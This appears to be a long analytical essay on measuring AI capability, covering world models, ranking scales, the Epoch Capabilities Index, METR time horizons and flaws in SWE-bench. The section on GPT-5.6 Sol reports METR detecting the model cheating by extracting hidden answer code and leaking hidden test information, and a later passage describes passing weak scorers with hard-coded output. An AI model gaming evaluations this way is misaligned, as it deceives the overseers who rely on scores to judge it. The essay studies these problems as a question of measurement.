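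Among language models, problem-solving ability seems only loosely related to having a coherent world model. In the 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues, eight models attempted puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 got them all right, but scored only 0.21 for treating different sets of clues as equivalent when they left the same arrangements possible. Mixtral solved 88% and scored 0.35. Across the eight models, accuracy had a correlation of about 0.5 with this score and about 0.6 with the score for telling different situations apart. With so few models, the true correlations could be much higher or close to zero.

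A loose definition avoids these problems by counting every successful system as having a world model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model inside. They then recover something like Conant and Ashby's claim by showing that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. This may be a helpful way to describe such creatures. But if any success is enough to justify the interpretation, "it succeeded because it had a model" only restates that it succeeded. To use world models as a measure of capability, we need a definition that some successful systems could fail to meet.

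### Chen's addition of benefit

Joseph Chen defines intelligence as predicting the future accurately and being able to benefit from the prediction. He gives the example of two people who both expect rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. If intelligence were just prediction, they would be equally intelligent, and so would an equally accurate weather-forecasting system. Chen thinks most people would reject both conclusions.

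The second ingredient, which he calls "gainability", is thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. In another example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and rents them out when everyone needs one. The second person benefits much more from the same prediction.

Chen also divides prediction into two kinds. Reactive prediction is a fast response to something happening now, such as jumping out of the way of a truck. Spontaneous prediction needs no trigger and includes making plans, forming hypotheses and revising them as evidence comes in. He recommends testing reactive prediction with strict time limits and a single attempt, and spontaneous prediction with plenty of time and the relevant background knowledge.

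His definition handles some of the earlier cases better than prediction alone. It excludes the person who carries an umbrella every day out of habit, since staying dry has to result from the prediction. It also doesn't imply that every successful system has a world model, because a tester can ask for predictions separately. Chen suggests testing a laundry robot, for example, by asking it when to hang the clothes out and bring them in, then measuring how wet they are at the end.

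Chen's definition doesn't solve the problem of shortcuts, though. Chen would presumably deny that the orbit network is intelligent because it gains nothing from its predictions. But if somebody used the network to point a telescope, its predictions would become useful while its model of gravity remained as wrong as before. The shortest-route network benefits from its predictions on ordinary journeys but not when there are detours. Whether it meets the definition depends on which journeys the tester includes, so Chen's measure needs a task distribution as much as the others do.

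Chen also gives no rule for combining the two ingredients. If one laundry robot predicts the weather correctly 90% of the time and keeps 60% of the clothes dry, while another scores 70% and 80%, the definition doesn't determine which is more intelligent. Chen also says that a subject who thinks of many possible actions counts as highly intelligent even when its predictions are poor, which seems inconsistent with requiring both.

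Chen concludes that the AI agents now in wide commercial use can't count as intelligent, because they don't predict spontaneously and have no benefit of their own to pursue. The first reason looks out of date, because the way GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games is close to what Chen means by spontaneous prediction. The second is more about a system's motives than its capability. To compare capability, the tester can give both robots the goal of dry clothes, whether or not either robot has its own motive to pursue it.

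## Can systems be ranked, and can the gaps between them be measured?

Chen's two laundry robots can't be ranked overall until somebody decides how much good forecasts matter compared with dry clothes. The same is true of any two systems when each is better than the other at something. Suppose system A scores 80 on one ability and 40 on another, while system B scores 60 and 70. A has the higher weighted average only if the first ability gets more than 60% of the weight.

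Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. A third system, C, with scores of 85 and 75, is better than A and B at each ability, so it beats both under any weighting. In technical terms, C dominates A and B. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so without weights they have no order. A ranking that leaves some pairs unordered is called a partial order.

Dominance gets rarer as the list of abilities grows. If ten abilities were unrelated, one system would dominate the other in only 1 out of 512 randomly chosen pairs. If any two abilities had a correlation of 0.5, roughly the figure for people's test scores, it would happen in about 18% of pairs, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

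People can often rank more pairs of systems without agreeing on exact weights. If everyone accepts that the first ability deserves between 30% and 50% of the weight, B beats A throughout that range, so their remaining disagreement doesn't affect the ranking.

### Uneven abilities

Current AI systems have very uneven abilities by human standards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calls AI abilities "jagged" and expects these task lengths to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

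Companies' models also differ in what they do best. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates each model's overall level and checks where it does better or worse than that level predicts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

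In November 2026 METR added tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although METR found in the same update that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

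### The case against a single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that unevenness like this rules out a single scale of intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they treat general intelligence as success at many kinds of goal in many environments, but they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weight the enormous number of possible goals and environments. A "Model X" could give a system an intelligence level of 3.56, but an equally plausible "Model Y" would give it a very different level.

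Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think people misjudge AI because its pattern of strengths is unfamiliar. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. If intelligence were a single scale, a mistake that silly would put the classifier far below us. They compare the mistake to an optical illusion, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. They warn enthusiasts as well as sceptics, because a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

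The best reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel is that their argument against a single scale depends on how closely abilities are correlated. They say such a scale throws away a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak, but among language models most are strong. Krakauer calculated 28 correlations between eight benchmarks and found an average of 0.82, with none below 0.42. When scores are this closely related, most reasonable weightings will put most models in a similar order. There are exceptions, such as a correlation of only 0.04 in the same data between a programming test and a harder version of MMLU, though this was based on a small number of models.

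This reply works much better for comparing language models with each other than for comparing them with people. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that each group has its own common scale, because human brains are fairly similar to one another, as are language models, but that the two scales correspond only loosely. For example, a bar exam score is better evidence of how well a person could manage a client's case than of how well a model could.

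Chilson and Schwitzgebel also make a comparison of their own, writing that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A partial order allows this kind of ranking, which holds under nearly any weighting. Their argument seems right about precise scores and about close contests between very different systems, but it doesn't rule out calling a 2026 model more capable than a 2020 model that it beats at practically everything.

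### Comparing reasoning, world models and optimisation

If tests of reasoning, world models and optimisation always ranked systems in the same order, the choice of test would hardly matter. It is unclear whether anyone has given the same systems all three kinds of test.

Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models seating puzzles that tested both reasoning and world models, and results on the two were only loosely related. The study did not test optimisation. Anthropic's training-code task measures optimisation but not world models.

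For a proper comparison, researchers could give thirty or more models new reasoning problems, questions about an environment that has just changed, and a program to speed up with a fixed amount of computing time. They could then rank the models on each task and check whether the rankings agree among models of about the same age, since newer models would probably do better on all three.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

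Even a complete ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between systems are. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much information their numbers carry, and three of his types are relevant here.

An ordinal scale gives only the order, like places in a race, where the winner may have finished a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, so the increase from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as from 20 to 30. But the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as temperature in kelvins, has a true zero. Measured from absolute zero, 20 degrees Celsius is only about 3.5% hotter than 10.

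| Statement | Ordinal | Interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is better than A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The step from B to C is bigger than the step from A to B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Progress is speeding up | No | Yes | Yes |
| Progress is twice as fast as it was | No | Yes | Yes |
| B is twice as good as A | No | No | Yes |

Saying that a system is improving "twice as fast" requires less of a measurement scale than saying it is "twice as good", because the first claim compares two differences. If a room was warming by 2 degrees Celsius an hour and now warms by 4, it is warming twice as fast in Fahrenheit too.

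A ratio scale for test scores isn't necessarily a ratio scale for the ability behind them. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first has 50% more right answers, but that doesn't mean she is 50% better at maths. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that scores can still rank people when they are only loosely connected to ability, since the pupil with more right answers is probably better. Saying how much better she is requires the connection to be almost exact.

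Chess ratings, for example, can be converted into a ratio scale, the odds of winning. Doubling a player's strength on that scale doubles their odds against every opponent. This is a sensible measure of skill in chess, where being good and being likely to win are nearly the same thing. Odds of winning are a less useful measure elsewhere. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, and an employer who is very good at spotting small differences chooses her nearly every time. Her odds of getting the job might be a hundred times Bob's, but she still does only 10% more work. Similarly, a model that wins 99.9% of programming contests against another isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at programming.

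### The same progress on different scales

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. Suppose a company's models have horizons of 60, 120, 240 and 480 minutes, released at equal intervals. Suppose also that a model with a horizon of H minutes succeeds at a one-hour task with probability H/(H + 60), and at a 16-hour task with probability H/(H + 960). The same four models then look like this:

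| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in minutes | 60 | 120 | 240 | 480 | Growing |
| Doublings since model 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Steady |
| Success on a one-hour task | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | Shrinking |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 6% | 11% | 20% | 33% | Growing |

The models are the same in every row, but their progress accelerates when measured in minutes, is steady when measured in doublings and slows when measured by success on the one-hour task. Success on a fixed task shows progress slowing if the task is short and accelerating if it is long. All of these measures are valid. A firm that needs one-hour tasks done will get most of the benefit early, while a firm with 16-hour tasks will gain more from each new model than from the last.

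A sudden change in the trend depends less on the choice of scale. If the horizon had doubled every four months for years and then began doubling every two months, the graph would bend sharply at that date whether it showed minutes, doublings or success rates. Switching between these scales can straighten a gentle curve or bend a straight line, but it can't remove or create a sharp corner. A change in the test itself could still create one.

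### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one number, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Most models have been tested on only some of them. The original data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Averaging each model's scores would therefore favour models that had been tested on easy benchmarks.

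The index instead estimates how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. When a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

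The formula can link models that have never taken the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, so that a score of 73% means a model is 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% means it is 10 points below.

1. Model A takes only the first benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty.
2. Model B scores 73% on the first benchmark, which puts it 10 points above A.
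3. B scores 27% on the second benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above B.
4. Model C takes only the second benchmark and scores 50%, so C is 20 points above A.

Because real scores are noisy and the slopes aren't known beforehand, Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that best fit the scores. It reports a range of plausible values for each model. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the top or bottom give little information. Finally, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

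Those two numbers are conventions, and changing them can change the percentage gap between two models even if the models stay the same. The index therefore can't support a claim that one model is "twice as good" as another. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the current scale. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5's score was 46% higher than that of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2.65 against 1.81).

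Epoch AI's *FAQ* treats ECI as an interval scale, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This is harder to defend, because the equal spacing depends on assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. A curve made of straight lines fits the data about equally well and would space the models a little differently.

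The results haven't always matched people's impressions either. In the original analysis, the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was perhaps half as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, yet many people had been more impressed by the earlier jump. The index may have been inaccurate for GPT-3, because the data on it were sparse. People could also be judging something other than the ability to score well on benchmarks.

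A single overall score also doesn't show how a model's performance differs between subjects. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the score using only benchmarks from one subject, such as mathematics or software engineering. If a model's mathematics score is higher than its overall score, it does better on mathematics benchmarks than on the others.

### A possible acceleration in 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a change of pace in the best models' scores in April 2024. Before then, the scores rose by 0.352 units a year on the original scale. Afterwards they rose by 0.689, or 1.95 times as fast. An ordinary change of scale shouldn't produce a bend this sudden. However, the method isn't very reliable. On simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average.

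*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the test itself may have changed. The many new benchmarks that appeared around 2024 concentrated on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were especially good at. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards also had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. If the method doesn't correct for this properly, steady progress could look faster once the newer tests dominate. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, since steeper benchmarks could also have arrived without distorting the index.

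METR's time horizons also showed a possible acceleration in 2024, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to four. The essay offers a similar explanation for this. METR's task collection combines a set of very short software exercises with a set of longer ones, and the trend bends roughly where models finish the short set and start making progress on the long one. The acceleration could still be real, but because both measures may have the same fault, their agreement is weaker evidence than independent confirmation would be.

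### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which reduces the influence of very slow ones. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

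METR then has the model attempt each task six times, in a harness that gives it tools. There are more than a hundred tasks, and a computer can mark them automatically. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, H is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When β is 1, this becomes H/(H + t), the formula behind the table of four models. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model that completes four-hour tasks half the time completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time.

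The four hours in a four-hour horizon is the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes several times faster. The model's chance of success can also vary between tasks of the same length, so it doesn't have a 50% chance on every four-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because the work divides into independent pieces.

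A model's horizon depends on which people METR times. Its contractors start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than contractors at some tasks from the engineers' daily work. If people completed every task ten times faster, a ten-hour horizon would become one hour, but the number of doublings between two models would stay the same.

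Time horizons also depend on whether the model may write out its reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models that have to answer without doing so ("CoT" is short for "chain of thought"). Leading models such as GPT-5.5 then have a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and this has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The tests came from 43 benchmarks in different fields, so some of the difference from METR's results comes from the tasks rather than the ban on written reasoning.

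### What a longer horizon measures

Time has a true zero, so METR's measure is a ratio scale for the length of tasks. It makes sense to say that one model can do tasks twice as long as another can, but it is less clear that this makes it twice as capable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability, the 426 minutes gained in that single update would be more than all the previous progress in AI combined.

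*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that doublings of task length may be closer to what people mean by capability than hours are, because the time people need seems to rise exponentially with difficulty. Someone who knows their times tables may answer a multiplication question in a second, but a university-level problem could take them weeks. Measured this way, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, which is large but not absurd. The choice of unit is partly a matter of interpretation, according to the essay. Hours are the natural unit if an employer cares about how long a piece of work it can hand over.

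The two best-known graphs of AI progress show largely the same trend and differ mainly in this choice. ECI rises in roughly a straight line, while time horizons curve steeply upwards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a model's capability score predicted the logarithm of its time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. At the index's launch, 5 points of ECI corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on the original scale, very roughly 15 points on the current one, which would mean a doubling every four months.

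In this comparison, two broad measures agree well on the same models. But both rely heavily on programming and reasoning, so their agreement gives little indication of how a test of world models would rank the same systems.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On others it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

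| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Even the model's rank is uncertain, because it would be slightly behind Opus 4.6 at 11.3 hours and far ahead at 71 hours.

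Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with a task it didn't do as instructed. Counting it as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, when it might have done it as instructed if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving out the run avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this capable.

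METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing ones. Apart from the problem of cheating, METR says its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time has to be estimated beyond the available data, and a few changed results can alter that estimate a lot.

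### Trends in late 2026

METR has changed its set of tasks more than once. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set. The estimates changed somewhat but generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, it added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

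The exponential trend has continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This is close to the earlier figure of four months, but over a year it would mean a tenfold increase instead of an eightfold one. The figures are too imprecise to show that the doublings are speeding up.

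A separate METR report on Anthropic gives stronger evidence of an acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic uses, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

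The figure "1.9 times as fast" compares two rates of improvement, so it needs an interval scale but no true zero. If the index spaces models unevenly, the figure could be too high or too low. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

The result also depends on which models are included. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that results from the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Outsiders can't test those models, and Infobae reports that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR thought most useful.

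A different set of tasks gives a much slower trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at OpenAI and Google data on how their staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected from METR's chart. Both sets of figures can be right, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, while everyday research is messier. METR's tasks are better for comparing two models under the same conditions, but Naam's figures are more useful to a research manager deciding how much work to hand over to AI.

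## Does a higher score show a higher ability?

Success at METR's self-contained tasks doesn't guarantee success at everyday work, and any benchmark raises the same problem. Suppose model A solves 60% of the problems in a programming benchmark and model B solves 80%. Someone who concludes that B is better at programming assumes that B would lead on other problems of the same kind, that such problems are a fair sample of programming, and that B solved the benchmark problems by programming well. The score has construct validity as a measure of programming ability to the extent that evidence supports these assumptions.

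*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that a test needs this kind of support whenever people interpret it as a measure of something that has no operational definition. Boring didn't need this support, because he defined measurable intelligence as the test score.

Companies have relied heavily on the programming benchmark SWE-bench to compare models. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem comes from a real issue that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the project's code, and has to resolve the issue by changing the code. Hidden tests then check that the change works and hasn't broken anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems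 and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

### Four kinds of evidence that a model is better at programming

Content validity is the extent to which a test's tasks cover the ability it is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified uses only Python. Its successor, SWE-bench Pro, has 731 public tasks in four languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Both ask for changes to existing projects, so neither tests whether a model can design a program from scratch or notice that a customer has asked for the wrong thing. A lead on either is better evidence that B is good at making requested changes to existing code than that it is good at programming in general.

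A test's coverage can also be uneven in less obvious ways. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Because AIME bans calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show how well a model copes with awkward ones.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same ability. If B really is better at programming, it should also score higher on other programming tests, and experienced programmers who compare the two models' code without knowing which model wrote it should usually prefer B's. The programmers' judgement would add more evidence than a second benchmark built from public code, because both benchmarks could be wrong for the same reason.

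Discriminant validity means that the score differs from measures of other things. Bean and colleagues report that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a specific format, which can itself be difficult for a model, and they suggest testing that skill separately. If programming scores ranked models in the same order as a test of following formatting instructions, B's lead might come from formatting its answers correctly.

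This evidence is hard to get for language models because most of their scores rise together, partly with size. For this reason, Kearns separates size from ability in his statistical model. To show that B has a particular ability in programming, a tester could compare it with models that match its scores in mathematics and reading.

A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict performance elsewhere. In that case, developers who switch from A to B should get more working code on their own projects. Evidence of predictive validity can be weak even for a famous benchmark. Dhar and colleagues found that the pattern of models' scores on ARC-AGI didn't carry over to practical tests, including one of programming. That is a reason not to choose a programming assistant by its ARC-AGI score, though it doesn't show whether SWE-bench would be a better guide.

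### What benchmark designers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often designers provide such evidence. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, mostly for the years up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they aimed to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

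Of the articles, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. The reviewers counted even fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the tasks resemble real work. About 35% compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, and 31% with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These checks matter even for a benchmark as large as SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems. If two equally good models each solve about 80% of problems, and luck affects each separately, their scores will differ by five or more percentage points about one time in twenty. A lead of one or two points is therefore very weak evidence of higher ability.

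The review has limits. One expert did most of the work on each article, and when a second expert checked 46 of them, the two agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. And a benchmark may be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. A score can also be good evidence for a narrow claim without being good evidence for a broader one. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, to be generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

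### A measurement problem from the social sciences

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers keep running into these problems because they are trying to do social science without its methods. Political scientists who measure democracy, for instance, also have to measure something abstract whose meaning people dispute. Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from political science that has four levels, which can be applied to programming:

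1. The background concept is everything that people mean by "good at programming".
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, such as "fixes reported faults in existing projects without causing new ones".
3. The measurement instrument is the set of problems, the hidden tests and the rule for adding up results.
4. The measurement is the score, say 80%.

They complain that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. As a result, people argue about a benchmark without noticing that their complaints differ. One critic of SWE-bench may think that real programming includes deciding what to build, which is an objection to the definition. Another may think that the hidden tests reject correct answers, which is an objection to the instrument. Better tests would answer only the second objection. People who employ programmers could contribute to the argument about the definition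 even if they couldn't understand the tests.

The second level is close to what Carnap called an explicatum. Skipping it makes results hard to compare. Wallach and colleagues note that the MATH benchmark is about mathematical problem-solving, while FrontierMath is about what AI could contribute to mathematical research. A model could lead on one and trail on the other without either score being wrong. They also cite a failure of discriminant validity, in which some mathematics scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in a system's training data.

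They consider the objection that evaluating AI isn't social science, and reply that people use these systems for subjective, human tasks, so measuring them is a new kind of social science. This is more convincing for a concept like demeaning language, their main example, than for whether a program runs. But the method doesn't depend on calling evaluation social science. Competent programmers disagree about whether code is readable or worth maintaining, and hidden tests can't settle those disagreements.

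### Getting a higher score without more ability

A model can most easily get a higher score if it has already seen the answers. Because SWE-bench uses public code, the original fixes may be in the training data. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem's description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the approximate version in which this setting was added to the software, so it seems to have memorised some of the project's history.

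OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced details of some original fixes. Gemini reproduced the description and fix for one problem when given little more than the problem's identification number.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but it doesn't show how much of their scores came from memory. The 31 suspicious successes would be worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may also have had a strategic reason to discredit a benchmark on which its rivals looked good. But anyone can check the examples OpenAI published, and its own model was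 among those implicated.

Developers can also tune a model to a test without training it on the answers. Suppose a company makes 20 versions of a model, each of which can solve half of all problems of a certain kind. It tries them all on the same 500 problems and publishes the best result. That result will typically be about 54% through luck alone, and the same version will score about 50% on new problems. Bean and colleagues point out that a similar effect can build up across a field, as researchers keep the methods that happen to suit a popular benchmark.

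Branford and Kraft describe a less innocent case. After Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score might be accurate, but they didn't all come from the same model. Branford and Kraft also criticise OpenAI for funding the FrontierMath benchmark while keeping its role secret until it announced o3. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. This gives outsiders less reason to trust o3's score, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

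A third way is to exploit the scorer. If a task asks for a program that sorts any list of names, but the test checks only one list, a program that always prints that list in order will pass. METR had to decide how to count such tricks when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. Weak tests can also inflate a score without any cheating, because an incomplete solution may pass.

### Faulty problems

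Problems with mistakes in them can push a score in either direction. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers looked at each one, and they found that at least 59.4% had serious faults:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function with the name "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned.
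- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose these problems because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If all 82 had been impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen them could have scored at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so much of their apparent remaining weakness may have been due to flaws in the benchmark.

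These faults make a capable model fail if it has to rely on the description, while a model that has memorised the original fix can still pass. Faulty problems and memorisation can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves 90% of the 418 other problems and none of the 82 faulty ones, while model B solves 85% of the 418 and has memorised the answers to 31 of the faulty ones. A scores 75.2% and B scores 77.2%, although A solves more of the problems that test programming fairly.

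OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. The AI-assisted review put the figure at 27.4%, and human engineers put it at 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

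Some of the broken tasks are too easy to pass because weak tests let incomplete solutions through. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, while the AI-assisted review put it at 4.1%. Most of the other broken tasks have hidden or misleading requirements. By either count, faults other than weak tests affect more than 23% of the benchmark, so if they made a task impossible, no model could have scored above 77%. Since the best score is 80.3%, models must have passed some of these tasks. They may have used real programming skill to guess the missing requirement from the surrounding code, or they may just have remembered it. OpenAI had earlier found less memorisation in SWE-bench Pro than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

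The audits make the exact score, and any small lead, hard to interpret, but they don't show that the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% was illusory. The rise is much larger than the share of broken tasks. Even if every broken task went from failure to success, the models would still have gained about 27 points on the sound ones.

### More code, but few more releases

Researchers can check benchmarks against what happens when people use the models for work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

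The main measure of coding activity was commits, or saved sets of related changes. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%.

The figures of 180% and 30% don't cover quite the same tools. Agents that work alone can't publish a release, so Demirer and colleagues left them out of the second figure, and the matching increase in commits is 140%. The gap is still very large, and it widens steadily as the work gets closer to a finished product:

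| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

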